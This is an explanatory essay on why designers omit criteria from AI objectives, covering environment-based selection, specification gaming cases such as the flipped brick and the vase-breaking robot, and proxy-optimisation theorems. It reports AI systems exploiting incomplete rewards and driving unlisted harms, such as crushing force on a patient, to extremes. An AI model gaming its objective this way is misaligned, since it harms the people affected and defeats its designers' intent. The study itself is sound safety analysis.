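# Writing down every design criterion versus letting an environment select: the problem of forgotten criteria in AI design

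## What does it mean to let an environment choose a design?

In automated design, a computer generates candidate designs, judges each one, keeps the better ones and varies them again. Engineers already design antennas and robot controllers this way, and companies train AI systems by a related procedure. All such methods need a way to tell good candidates from bad ones. Usually a person writes down what counts as good, and that person may forget something. A *criterion* is anything about a design or its effects that its designers or users care about, which includes far more than they write down.

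One proposed remedy for forgotten criteria is *environment-based selection*, which replaces the list of criteria with a chosen environment. The designer puts candidates into that environment and keeps the ones that persist or succeed there, much as natural selection keeps the organisms that survive and reproduce. This is appealing because a fault can count against a candidate even if nobody thought to list it.

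### Chvykov's growing cars

Between 30 January and 12 February 2022, the physicist Pavel Chvykov argued for this remedy in three short posts on LessWrong, an online forum where the risks of advanced AI are a major topic. The first, *Can we grow cars instead of building them?*, begins with a tree that bears ready-made cars. Chvykov then imagines aliens who cannot tell humans apart from the surrounding matter. A car factory would already look like such a tree to them, so the line between growing and building depends partly on the observer's perspective. One commenter replied that horses are already cars that grow.

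In the second post, *Building cars we don't understand*, Chvykov argues that the difference is how well people understand the process. Engineers have worked out every step of even a fully robotic factory, but nobody quite understands how an apple tree makes apples. Growing a car would mean letting some process generate the design information that engineers otherwise supply. A reader objected that commercial apples are mostly man-made hybrids, which growers propagate by cutting and grafting, and that no single person understands every step in making a car either. The objection is fair, and it makes the distinction a matter of degree, depending on how much of the design comes from people rather than the process.

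In the third post, Chvykov argues that any process that designs without a human planner needs a feedback loop with a computation that rates candidates as good or bad. A person can write that computation by hand, but must then remember every criterion that matters. Chvykov connects this to a central worry in AI risk research, that people might forget to specify that a machine must not kill everyone while it works on a better toaster. In nature, selection depends on how well an organism does in its target environment (roughly, how reliably its genes spread), so nobody has to list the criteria. Chvykov proposes to evaluate artificial things the same way, by their stability in a turbulent environment, and he reports that he and his colleagues used the idea to get collective behaviour out of a swarm of simple robots.

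Chvykov requires that the environment be one in which a design can be stable only if it shows the behaviour that people want. Write G for the set of designs that are acceptable on every criterion, and S(E) for the set of designs that last in environment E. The condition is then S(E) ⊆ G, which means that every design that lasts must be acceptable. In Chvykov's example, someone who wants an animal that copes with cold should look in cold places or, given enough time, make a cold place and wait. For cold tolerance alone, the condition holds almost by definition. If the same person also wants the animal to be safe around children, the condition fails, because polar bears live in cold places too.

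Chvykov's other illustration, which he offers only as a near-example, comes from Meghalaya in north-east India, where Khasi and Jaintia villagers grow bridges over rivers from the aerial roots of a fig tree, *Ficus elastica*. The roots fuse into a stable structure, and *Living bridges using aerial roots of ficus elastica* records spans of up to 53 metres. Chvykov treats the scaffolding as an environment that selects the shape of the roots. *Constructing living buildings* describes a building process that takes 15 to 30 years. Builders guide young roots through a hollowed tree trunk that rests on bamboo, add layers until the roots support themselves, remove the trunk and bamboo, and load the bridge with stones, planks and dirt, partly to test it. The tree supplies strength and joints that nobody designed, but this is only a near-example because the builders fix the route and place the roots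 by hand, and they don't grow many bridges and keep only the ones that stand.

### One toaster, specified three ways

A person who wants a toaster can write down the toaster, a score for toasters, or a place in which toasters survive or fail.

Designers ordinarily write down the design itself, part by part. The designer Thomas Thwaites took apart a toaster and, according to The Independent's *How to make a toaster*, separated 404 parts. The museum record in the V&A's *The Toaster Project* lists the main materials as plastic for the shell, steel for the inner frame, nickel for the heating element, copper for the wires, and mica to insulate against heat and current. Somebody had to settle the shape, material and position of every part before the toaster could be manufactured. Designers who work this way don't have to write down their criteria. An engineer who has never written "must not electrocute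 the user" still puts mica where it belongs, because she applies her judgement to each part as she draws it.

That silent check disappears when a search does the drawing. The person now writes an *objective function*, a rule that gives each candidate a score, which the search then tries to raise. For a toaster d it might be

score(d) = a × evenness of browning − b × seconds per slice − c × cost of parts

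with the weights a, b and c also set by hand. Somebody must build a simulator or a test rig to measure these quantities, and must decide which features the search may vary. The process does the rest: it settles all 404 parts, or finds a way to do without half of them. The formula is a *proxy objective*, meaning the objective actually written down, which covers only part of what people want. Fire is an *omitted criterion*: people care about it and the formula does not test it. Nor is the omission neutral. A backup switch that cuts the current when the main one fails adds to the cost and does nothing for the browning, so a search on this score will tend to remove it. Researchers call it *specification gaming* when a design satisfies the letter of an objective and fails its purpose, and they have recorded many cases.

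The obvious reply is to add the missing term, as the people who write toaster standards do. UL 1026 is an American safety standard for household cooking appliances. According to Intertek's *Standard Update for UL 1026*, a revision in January 2016, when electric toasters had been on sale for about a century, added a requirement for a second control that cuts power to the heating elements if the first one fails. A manufacturer may leave this control out if the toaster passes a fire test. Testers disable the shut-offs, run the toaster for thirty minutes with white bread and then with frosted toaster pastries, and watch whether the food or a cheesecloth panel above it catches fire. The requirements even specify the pastry's strawberry filling and 16 grams of sugar. Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2018) describes two later revisions, one in August 2016 on compartments for lithium coin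 batteries and one in August 2017 on racks that might fall out of toaster ovens. The listing for ANSI's *Standard for Electric Household Cooking and Food Serving Appliances* (2026) shows another revision in June 2026, mostly about pressure cookers.

The pastry test already works a little differently from an item on a list. The testers put the toaster in a bad situation and check the cheesecloth, so nobody has to list the ways a toaster can start a fire.

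Suppose a firm writes no score at all. It puts a thousand varied toasters in a thousand kitchens for a year. It then copies the ones still in use, with small changes, drops the designs that broke, burned or ended up in a cupboard, and repeats this for many rounds. The firm still decides which kitchens take part, how long a trial lasts, how the copies vary and what counts as "still in use". The process supplies the parts and, this time, the criteria and their weights. Nobody has to think of crumbs in advance, because households stop using toasters that jam on them and the firm then drops those designs. *Selection pressure* is the degree to which differences in a trait change a design's chance of staying in the population. The pressure against jamming is strong here. There is close to zero pressure towards a recyclable shell, since few households keep or discard a toaster for that reason.

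Chvykov's own toaster example fits this set-up badly, because the criterion he imagines somebody forgetting concerns what the machine that designs toasters does to people while it works. Trying out toasters in a thousand kitchens would not test that machine. An environment that did would have to contain the machine and something it could harm.

Biologists who breed microbes and enzymes in the laboratory also choose between a score and an environment, and their experience is the best practical evidence on how hard Chvykov's condition is to meet. Lalejini, Dolson and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial selection methods from evolutionary computing show promise for directed evolution*, distinguish screening, in which the experimenter measures each variant and propagates the best, from selection, in which the experimenter arranges the surroundings so that the wanted trait helps an organism to grow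 or survive. *Directed Evolution Methods for Enzyme Engineering* describes the starkest form of selection, in which experimenters put cells into conditions where only those with the wanted enzyme can grow, and then collect the survivors. Under the right conditions, this is the fastest method. But many enzymes have no such link to survival, and survival is too coarse a measure to separate a good enzyme from a slightly better one. Lalejini and colleagues add that creating the link can take substantial knowledge of both the organism and the function, and they consider screening more versatile because the experimenter can look at the wanted trait directly. The environment in these experiments enforces a criterion that somebody had already identified, which is useful but does not yet solve the problem of forgotten criteria.

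### Reinforcement learning and evolutionary search

*Reinforcement learning* is learning by trial and reward. At each step an agent, the program that makes the decisions, receives an observation, takes an action and gets back a number, the reward. Its *policy* is the rule that turns what it has seen so far into probabilities for its next action, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward it can expect. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, write that total as J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where π is the policy, E is the average over chance, each r is the reward at one step, and γ is a number below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. When the agent is a language model, its actions are mostly stretches of text, including calls to outside tools. The *training environment* consists of the tasks, the tools, the real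 or simulated surroundings and the *grader*, which is the program, model or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded. The word "environment" can mislead, because a training environment may itself contain a written list of criteria. Li and colleagues define the environment to include the reward function, and *ClawEnvKit* (2026), a system that generates environments for tool-using agents, scores each attempt by a weighted sum of separate checks.

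*Evolutionary search* works on a population of candidates. The programmer chooses a data structure to represent them, a measure of their quality, and rules for selection and variation. The program then picks parents by measured quality, mutates or recombines them, and repeats the cycle, as Eiben and Smith explain in *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things*. The measure of quality, called the *fitness function*, is the algorithm's objective function. For a legged robot, it might be the distance the robot walks before it falls, an example from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018). Evolutionary search can also produce unusual designs. One evolved antenna flew on NASA's ST5 spacecraft, and Eiben and Smith note that many of the candidate antennas had structures that expert designers would have been unlikely to draw. AlphaEvolve,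 a recent Google DeepMind system, evolves computer programs. A language model rewrites the better programs, and an evaluator, typically supplied by the user, runs each new one and returns a score, as Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*.

The two methods overlap. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to mathematics, describes it as a reinforcement-learning environment in which the state is a program, the actions are edits to it, and the reward is the user's score. On this account, whether a result counts as correct depends on how the user specified the scoring. The user therefore has a difficult task. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied 11 mathematicians across more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments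 and argue that people usually work out what they want by running experiments, rather than beginning with a complete statement of it.

So most evolutionary search lacks the feature of natural selection that attracted Chvykov. Eiben and Smith explain that in an algorithm, the programmer defines fitness in advance and it drives reproduction, whereas in nature an observer works out fitness afterwards from which organisms reproduced. Researchers do run the natural kind of selection on computers. Lehman and colleagues describe digital organisms that compete for processor time or storage space with no explicit fitness function, and *How Information Evolves* (2026) derives selection from persistence alone, with no target. But Lehman and colleagues also observe that such systems typically serve no direct engineering purpose, and that scientists use them to study evolution. Because such a process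 has no goal, no criterion can be missing from its goal, but there is also no reason to expect it to produce a particular useful object, such as a toaster.

Chvykov wants to get the desired result without a list of criteria. In his proposal, what the designer wants enters when somebody builds or picks the environment. A firm that never thought of the frosted pastries will leave burning sugar out of its objective function. If it tests its toasters in a thousand kitchens where nobody eats pastries, the fire-prone ones will survive every round, and the omission will have moved from the list into the choice of kitchens. If it uses ordinary homes, a few of which happen to have pastries in the cupboard, it will catch a fault that none of its engineers had imagined. Should a designer expect selection by an environment to remove forgotten criteria, or just move them into the choice of environment?

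## Why do people who write objectives leave criteria out?

People leave criteria out for different reasons, and the reason partly determines whether an environment can supply what is missing. An engineer may never have thought of a criterion, or may have found it too obvious to mention. She may have had no way to measure it or no time to write it down. Some criteria matter only in situations that hadn't arisen when she wrote the objective. In every case the machine is built without the criterion, but the remedies differ. Asking a colleague may reveal an obvious criterion, but it won't help with one that nobody can measure.

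### The flipped brick

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. At first the arm earned a reward only when the bricks were stacked, and it learned nothing because random movements almost never stack bricks. The researchers therefore added smaller rewards of 0.125 for bringing the fingers close to the brick and 0.25 for getting the brick at least 3 centimetres above the table, with 1 for the finished stack. They treated the height as proof of a grasp, describing it as "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". In one version, however, the program measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm earned the grasping reward by flipping the brick over.

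The case became well known through Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, an article on DeepMind's website. In their account, the arm had to put a red brick on a blue one, and the reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face, which is on top when the brick lies upside down. They list what a fuller specification would include:

- the red brick's bottom face is high off the floor;
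- its top face is above its bottom face;
- its bottom face lines up with the top face of the blue brick.

It is easy to miss one of these conditions, they write. The full list rules out the flip, but it still has gaps. The arm can meet all three conditions while still gripping the red brick, which then falls when the fingers open. If "lines up" refers only to horizontal position, the red brick can hover well above the blue one. A careful engineer might add that the faces must touch and that the brick must stay put for two seconds after the arm lets go. Even then, the bricks might rest loosely on each other and separate when somebody lifts them. No condition so far covers how hard the arm presses or what it should do if a hand is in the way. Each addition takes a minute to write, but only after somebody has pictured the failure.

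Popov and colleagues eventually got the arm to learn from the plain "bricks stacked" reward. They started each trial at a random point in a successful run by a controller that could already stack. This change to the training environment let them drop the partial rewards that had caused the trouble, but they first needed a controller that could do the task.

### Criteria that nobody thought of

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump that only selects outcomes. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a stated outcome occurs. If the user connects it to a coin and asks for heads, the coin comes up heads, because time resets whenever it comes up tails. The user can also set a reset probability for each outcome. If outcome x has ordinary probability P(x) and reset probability r(x),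 the chance of ending up with x is proportional to P(x) × (1 − r(x)). For a fair coin with r = 0.99 for heads and 0.01 for tails, the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

Yudkowsky then imagines a user in a wheelchair whose mother is inside a burning building. The Pump doesn't understand English, so the user identifies her with a photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The Pump also has a Regret Button, and every wish automatically makes histories in which the user presses it extremely unlikely. This isn't a general safeguard against forgotten criteria, because it tests only whether somebody presses the button, and here a falling beam kills the user before that can happen.

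If the user adds a ban on explosions, the mother falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The user also cares whether she is burned or traumatised, whether she ever sees her friends again, and whether the family dog dies in the rescue. Yudkowsky concludes that a wish is safe only if it contains the user's whole morality.

One explanation is that people discard terrible plans before they notice them. Someone trying to help a person out of a burning building never considers blowing up the building, so they don't think to forbid it. A designer who tries to imagine everything that could go wrong has the same blind spot, and so may leave out the criteria that would rule out such plans.

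The Pump keeps or discards whole histories based on their results in the real world, without a simulator that could have bugs or a list of approved methods. This makes it closer to selection by an environment than to engineering from a parts list. It still fails, because the condition a history must meet to be kept is incomplete.

Yudkowsky's conclusion seems too strong for a weak Pump, which would make the same incomplete wish fairly safe. Suppose firefighters have a 1 in 10 chance of rescuing the mother, and the gas main has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exploding. If the settings favour the explosion by a factor of 10 because it throws her further, a rescue is still 100 times as likely as an explosion. If they favour it by a factor of 100,000, the explosion is 100 times as likely as a rescue.

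In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" saying that people had misread it as claiming that a superintelligent machine couldn't predict what humans value. Its argument is about how much a machine's goals would have to contain. A system may know, as today's language models do, that the user wants his mother alive, and still select for her distance from the burning building.

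### Criteria too obvious to mention

The user would have named the mother's survival at once if anybody had asked. Engineers who gather software requirements know this problem well. *Context-Driven Elicitation of Default Requirements* (2012) uses the term "default requirements" for those that customers don't mention because they follow from what customers consider normal. *Toward Methodical Discovery and Handling of Hidden Assumptions in Complex Systems* (2023) distinguishes undocumented assumptions that everyone involved would describe correctly if asked from assumptions that developers, customers and users have all missed despite working together diligently. Asking is therefore a fair test of whether people left a criterion out because they took it for granted or because they missed it, but somebody has to think of the question first.

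A criterion that seems obvious to a person has no effect on a machine's search for high scores unless it is part of the score. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. Suppose a faster trip scores higher, and the robot needs 10 seconds to go around the vase and 9.9 to go through it. The robot goes through it, because breaking the vase does not lower the score. According to the paper, an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference" to the rest.

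Because the robot is indifferent to the vase, it will accept any amount of damage to it for any gain, however small, whereas a removal man who cared even slightly about the vase would give up a tenth of a second to save it. A later theorem gives conditions under which such trades continue without limit. Amodei and colleagues also expect side effects to be harmful on average, since people have often arranged their surroundings to suit themselves and most disturbances undo some of that. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and it may not be feasible to list every such disruption. The designer wanted something closer to "move the box, subject to common-sense constraints", but nobody has written those constraints down.

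Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, imagine a human worker in the same room. Her contract pays her for each box and doesn't mention vases, but she walks around the vase anyway. In economics, a *complete contingent contract* states what the worker receives for every action in every possible state of the world, and people can hardly ever write one. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, because neither side means it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

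Human contracts work despite such gaps because courts and custom fill them with implied terms. A worker who breaks the vase may have to pay for it, may lose her job or reputation, and will probably feel bad. The implied terms protect her too, since nobody would expect her to finish the work if her employer locked her out. Both sides know this in advance, so they can reasonably sign a short contract. A reward function is also incomplete, but no court fills its gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, and that researchers should stop regarding them as drafting errors. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, for which a complete contract would have to specify the right reward for every possible input-output pair.

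Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that trying to copy the implied terms into the objective is as hopeless as trying to write a complete contract, because the terms depend so much on circumstances. If the boxes hold medical equipment that injured patients need urgently, nobody minds if the vase breaks. But the patients would mind a great deal if they believed that the vase was sacred and that breaking it would slow their recovery.

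### Criteria that are hard to measure or costly to write

People who write objectives leave out some criteria they know about because they can't measure them well. A school that pays teachers by test scores gets more test preparation and less creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair encourages them to recommend repairs that the car doesn't need. Economists who studied such cases found that it can be better to weaken the reward for what can be measured, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this result to AI. Designers of a self-driving car might need to reward speed less than they could, or the car will ignore the vaguer reward for making room for other drivers. Even a correct and measurable criterion can therefore make the result worse if related criteria are missing.

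Language models now write many reward functions, and they also leave criteria out. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, compares systems in which a model writes a reward, a simulated robot trains on it, and the model revises the reward after seeing the result. One robot learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored well on the task's standard reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

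The simulator could compute that force, and a separate score for the patient's preferences came out low. Force is hard to measure only when someone has to judge it from a video. Two of the researchers rated video clips for whether the robot had completed its task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark's scores at 0.78 on table-top jobs such as pressing a button, but at only 0.36 on jobs that involve caring for a patient. They also agreed with each other less about whether a robot had moved naturally (0.54) than about whether it had finished (0.83). Two raters are very few, but we would expect this pattern if success in caring for a patient depends on things that video doesn't show. The omission probably has a second cause. Task descriptions usually state what to achieve but leave out much of how to do it. For example, few people would think to tell a carer not to crush the patient's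 arm.

Engineers also omit criteria that they know and could measure, because working them all out would take too much work. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists eight attributes that a score for driving should cover: progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and the effects on everybody outside the car. The right weights may differ by region. Measures that regulators and companies use, such as miles per collision, cover two of the eight.

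*Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (2016), a survey of 228 organisations, found that incomplete or hidden requirements were among the most frequently cited problems. Respondents blamed time pressure, the lack of any check for completeness, inexperienced staff and poor methods of questioning customers. These are their own explanations, and teams that delivered a bad specification may prefer to blame the deadline rather than their own work. Still, money could reduce most of the causes they named.

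A list may contain every criterion and still fail because of the weights. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 experienced practitioners to train a creature in a small grid world to spend as much time as possible well fed. The creature could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. A reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, so there was almost nothing to forget. Even so, 53% of the practitioners chose numbers for which the best strategy differed from what they wanted. They tended to treat each number as a grade for the situation, whereas the learning algorithm adds the numbers up over time. For instance, if being hungry but not thirsty earns as much as being fed, the creature can stay by the water and drink.

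### Criteria that matter only later

In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's version of the vase story, the robot trains in an empty room and the vase appears only after the robot starts work, so the designer had no particular reason to think about vases.

Spacecraft engineers miss some requirements even though they take great care over them before launch. Lutz and Mikulski's *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* reports that people who build complex systems in critical fields keep discovering requirements during and after deployment. Their *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution* examines seven spacecraft whose onboard software needed new or changed requirements because of anomalies in flight.

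People who write contracts often plan for omissions. They leave a term open and expect to renegotiate when they know more, or they rely on a judge who will have better information. The nearest equivalent for a machine is to release it, watch it and revise its objective, which is sensible if people can recover from the first failure.

Economists also have a more radical answer, which resembles Chvykov's proposal. If nobody can list the agent's duties, the principal can sell the firm to the agent, who then bears the profits and losses and needs no list. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest an AI version, in which a system that tags photographs for a social network could earn its reward partly from the network's size, advertising income and press coverage. When Google's software labelled black people as gorillas, it probably hurt the company somewhat on all of these measures, though no engineer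 had listed that insult as a fault to avoid.

The world supplies the missing criterion here, much as the households did in the toaster trial. But an owner's profits reflect only the harms the owner has to pay for. If a factory can pollute a river for free, it will do so under any owner, and the market then omits the river's condition as a criterion.

### Why narrow products usually turn out well

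Written objectives often work. Engineers write adequate specifications for narrow products every day, and Yudkowsky's argument doesn't show that such specifications must fail. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, observed that the vast majority of machine-learning systems then in use did well-defined jobs such as recommending products or detecting card fraud, often alongside explicit rules against unwanted behaviour. In such jobs, people often notice a faulty specification quickly, and the damage is likely to be limited when they don't. Some proxies are also very good. For example, a program that makes few errors on a large set of labelled pictures will usually do well on new pictures too.

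Written specifications work for human engineers partly because an engineer considers a modest number of designs, most of them close to products that already work, so the specification needn't exclude the strange ones. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may exploit a slight misspecification that a poorer one would never discover. The poorer algorithm can then end up closer to what the designer wanted.

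People supply many of the remaining criteria when they see absurd results and object to them. Knox and colleagues examined published reward functions for self-driving cars and could work out the relevant scores for nine. Seven of the nine scored a drive that ends in a crash halfway higher than leaving the car parked. None of the nine required safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. These were research projects, one of them set in a racing game, so the figures are not a fair basis for judging commercial cars.

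Yet Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in how the trained cars behaved, and they suggest that trial and error explains this. All eight research teams that described their methods had repeatedly trained a car, watched it and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied. By watching the cars, they made up for some of what their poor reward formulas lacked. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 practitioners had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

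That help shrinks when software does the watching. In the experiments with simulated robots, a vision model scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome that mattered. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that people found the problem by looking at the clips, then rendered them again. People also miss faults that don't look absurd. Amazon trained a tool to rate job applicants from one to five stars, using the résumés of people it had already hired. The tool gave lower ratings to résumés containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain", and according to Rudner and Toner, the engineers took several months to discover this.

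## Why does an omitted criterion often end up at a bad extreme?

In *Of myths and moonshine*, a response to Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* on the website Edge, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) expects an omitted criterion, such as keeping a vase intact, to fare worse than it would by chance. When a system optimises a function of n variables and the objective depends on only k of them, Russell writes, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the outcome may be very bad for them. He compares this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

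A variable with no connection to the objective needn't change at all. For example, a search for a toaster that browns evenly needn't change the colour of the plug. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* suggests that Russell's claim is probably right if the system drives the variables in its objective to unusual values, but may fail if they only have to reach plausible ones.

### A model with limited resources

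*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a model in which the variables are connected because they compete for resources. The state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that a person cares about. Her utility U(s) rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. A function cost(s) rises with every attribute, and a state is feasible only if cost(s) ≤ 0, so she can't have unlimited amounts of everything. Each attribute i has a minimum value bᵢ.

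The person relies on a robot to change the world for her. She can't list all L attributes, so she gives it a proxy utility that depends on only J of them (J < L) and increases with each one. The robot then moves the world through feasible states until proxy utility approaches its highest possible value. The model includes no other assumptions about the route.

According to Theorem 1, if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor there. To see why, suppose that a robot designing toasters settles on one whose fire safety is missing from the proxy but still above its floor. Making the toaster slightly less fire-safe wouldn't change proxy utility, which doesn't depend on fire safety, but it would save money, because every attribute costs something. The robot could spend the saving on slightly more even browning, which is in the proxy. The new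 toaster would be feasible and have higher proxy utility, so the robot would not have settled on the old one.

As in the vase example, the robot accepts any rate of exchange, however bad. The proof also holds if nobody wrote the proxy down. An environment that rewards some attributes but not others would push the unrewarded ones down in the same way, provided they use resources the rewarded ones could use and selection runs to its limit.

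Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the final state may not be bad, since a person may accept the minimum of one thing in return for enough of another.

### A recommendation system

Their main example is a system that ranks content for users. The designer cares about ad revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D), and utility is A + B + C + D. User attention and screen space are limited, which the model represents by the constraint A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. Ad revenue is easy to measure but community well-being is extremely hard, so the designer settles for the proxy A + B.

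Suppose, to put numbers on this, that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts with diverse content and a healthy community but little revenue. If it raises A and B equally and lowers C and D equally, it passes through these states:

| A | B | C | D | Proxy (A + B) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
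| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The early trades raise utility. Lowering diversity from 7 to 6 frees 13 units of the budget, enough to raise ad revenue from 1 to about 3.7. Utility peaks at 20, the highest total the constraint allows, and then falls. In the last stretch, diversity and well-being each drop from 1 to 0, while revenue and engagement quality gain 0.07 each. The system still makes this trade because the trade raises the proxy by 0.14. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own run of the example, utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy included.

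This is a case of *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth describes a university department that rewards the number of publications. At first the department gets more successful research, but later it gets many variations of the same paper.

### When the loss has no limit

The floors at zero keep the loss in this example small. With lower floors, the loss depends on how the attributes trade off. Suppose there are two attributes, x and y, with utility x + y and the constraint eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2. The world starts at (0, 0), with utility 0, and the proxy is x alone. Because eʸ is always positive, x must stay below ln 2 (about 0.69), and the robot can approach that limit only by lowering y. If the floor for y is −3, the robot raises x to 0.67 and utility falls to −2.3. If the floor is −10, x rises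 to almost ln 2 and utility falls to −9.3. Moving the floor from −3 to −10 therefore raises x by less than 0.03 and lowers y by 7. With a floor of −1,000, utility would end near −999.

If the constraint is instead x + y ≤ 0, the robot still pushes y to its floor, but x rises by one unit for every unit that y falls. Utility ends at 0 wherever the floor is, so omitting y doesn't lower it.

Theorem 2 separates the two cases. It requires that, for every utility level u, the set of states that satisfy the cost constraint and have utility of at least u, ignoring the floors, is *compact*, which here means that the set contains its boundary and fits inside a finite box. Moving far enough in any direction then leads to a state that either violates the cost constraint or has utility below u. With the exponential constraint, neither attribute can exceed 0.69, so y can't fall below u − 0.69 without taking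 utility below u, and the set fits in a box. With x + y ≤ 0, the states (1, −1), (1,000, −1,000) and so on all have utility 0, and no finite box holds them all.

If the condition holds, fully optimising any proxy that omits an attribute leads to utility of u or worse, for any level u, however low, provided that the omitted attribute's floor is low enough. If the condition fails, at least one incomplete proxy lacks this guarantee. The argument resembles the proof of Theorem 1. Among the states with utility of at least u, one has the highest proxy utility. From there, the robot can lower the omitted attribute and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, which gives a higher proxy utility than any of those states. A robot that keeps raising proxy utility therefore ends up with utility below u.

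Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions that guarantee compactness. The main one is that an attribute's *sensitivity*, the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it, must shrink towards zero as the attribute grows. Diminishing returns of this kind are common.

Neth accepts Theorem 1 but thinks that compactness is the wrong test of whether a proxy does harm. The test is too weak because a floor may prevent the harm. For example, if the recommendation system had started at (3, 3, 3, 3), with a utility of 12, full optimisation of A + B would have raised utility to 14.14. The test is also too strong because it rules out any utility function with a lower limit, and a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

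Neth suggests a condition called Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor now and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. By Theorem 1, full optimisation must then leave the person worse off than when she started. The condition seems to hold for toasters, since a toaster with the least possible fire safety is worse than an ordinary one however evenly it browns. But harm can occur without Actual Balance. From (1, 1, 7, 7), the recommendation system could let well-being fall to zero and still reach a utility of 17.3 by spreading its budget over the other three attributes, so the condition fails. Optimising A + B still lowers utility to 14.14.

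### Two remedies

One remedy is to let the objective refer to the full state, so that the robot improves the attributes in the proxy while holding every other attribute where it was. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in utility. But the robot must also refuse trades that would raise utility by lowering an attribute outside the proxy. At (1, 1, 7, 7), diversity and well-being take up 98 of the 100 units in the budget, and revenue and engagement quality already use the other 2, so the robot cannot improve either one. From (1, 1, 5, 5), which leaves 48 units unspent, it could reach the best state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

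The other remedy is to revise the proxy repeatedly. At regular intervals, the person looks at the state of the world and keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off. Revision alone guarantees very little, because a robot could ruin an omitted attribute for a negligible gain before the next review. In the worst case, the person does best to switch the robot off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers omitted attributes only as far as its gains on the proxy require. They prove that when such a robot makes small improvements in the proxy, utility also improves, provided the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities.

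In the recommendation example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its level. At the start, this is 1/2 each for revenue and engagement quality and 1/14 each for diversity and well-being, so A + B is a good proxy. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are 1/10, so the designer should stop.

Combining the remedies gives a stronger guarantee. At each review, the person chooses a proxy containing the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the other attributes fixed. If utility and cost are also suitably smooth and curved, this process converges on the best feasible state. The recommendation system could first trade diversity for revenue, reaching (5, 1, 5, 7) and a utility of 18, and then trade well-being for engagement quality, reaching a utility of 20.

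Neth objects that this requires the person to measure every attribute and how strongly utility depends on it, and that someone who could do so would hardly need a proxy. Forgotten criteria make the difficulty worse, because a designer who has never thought of community well-being won't add it at the next review unless the damage is visible enough to make her think of it. She must also notice the damage in time, so the robot has to change the world slowly relative to how fast she reacts, and it must not interfere with her revisions. Other ways of repairing an objective try to reduce how much she has to know.

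### Competition and the strength of the search

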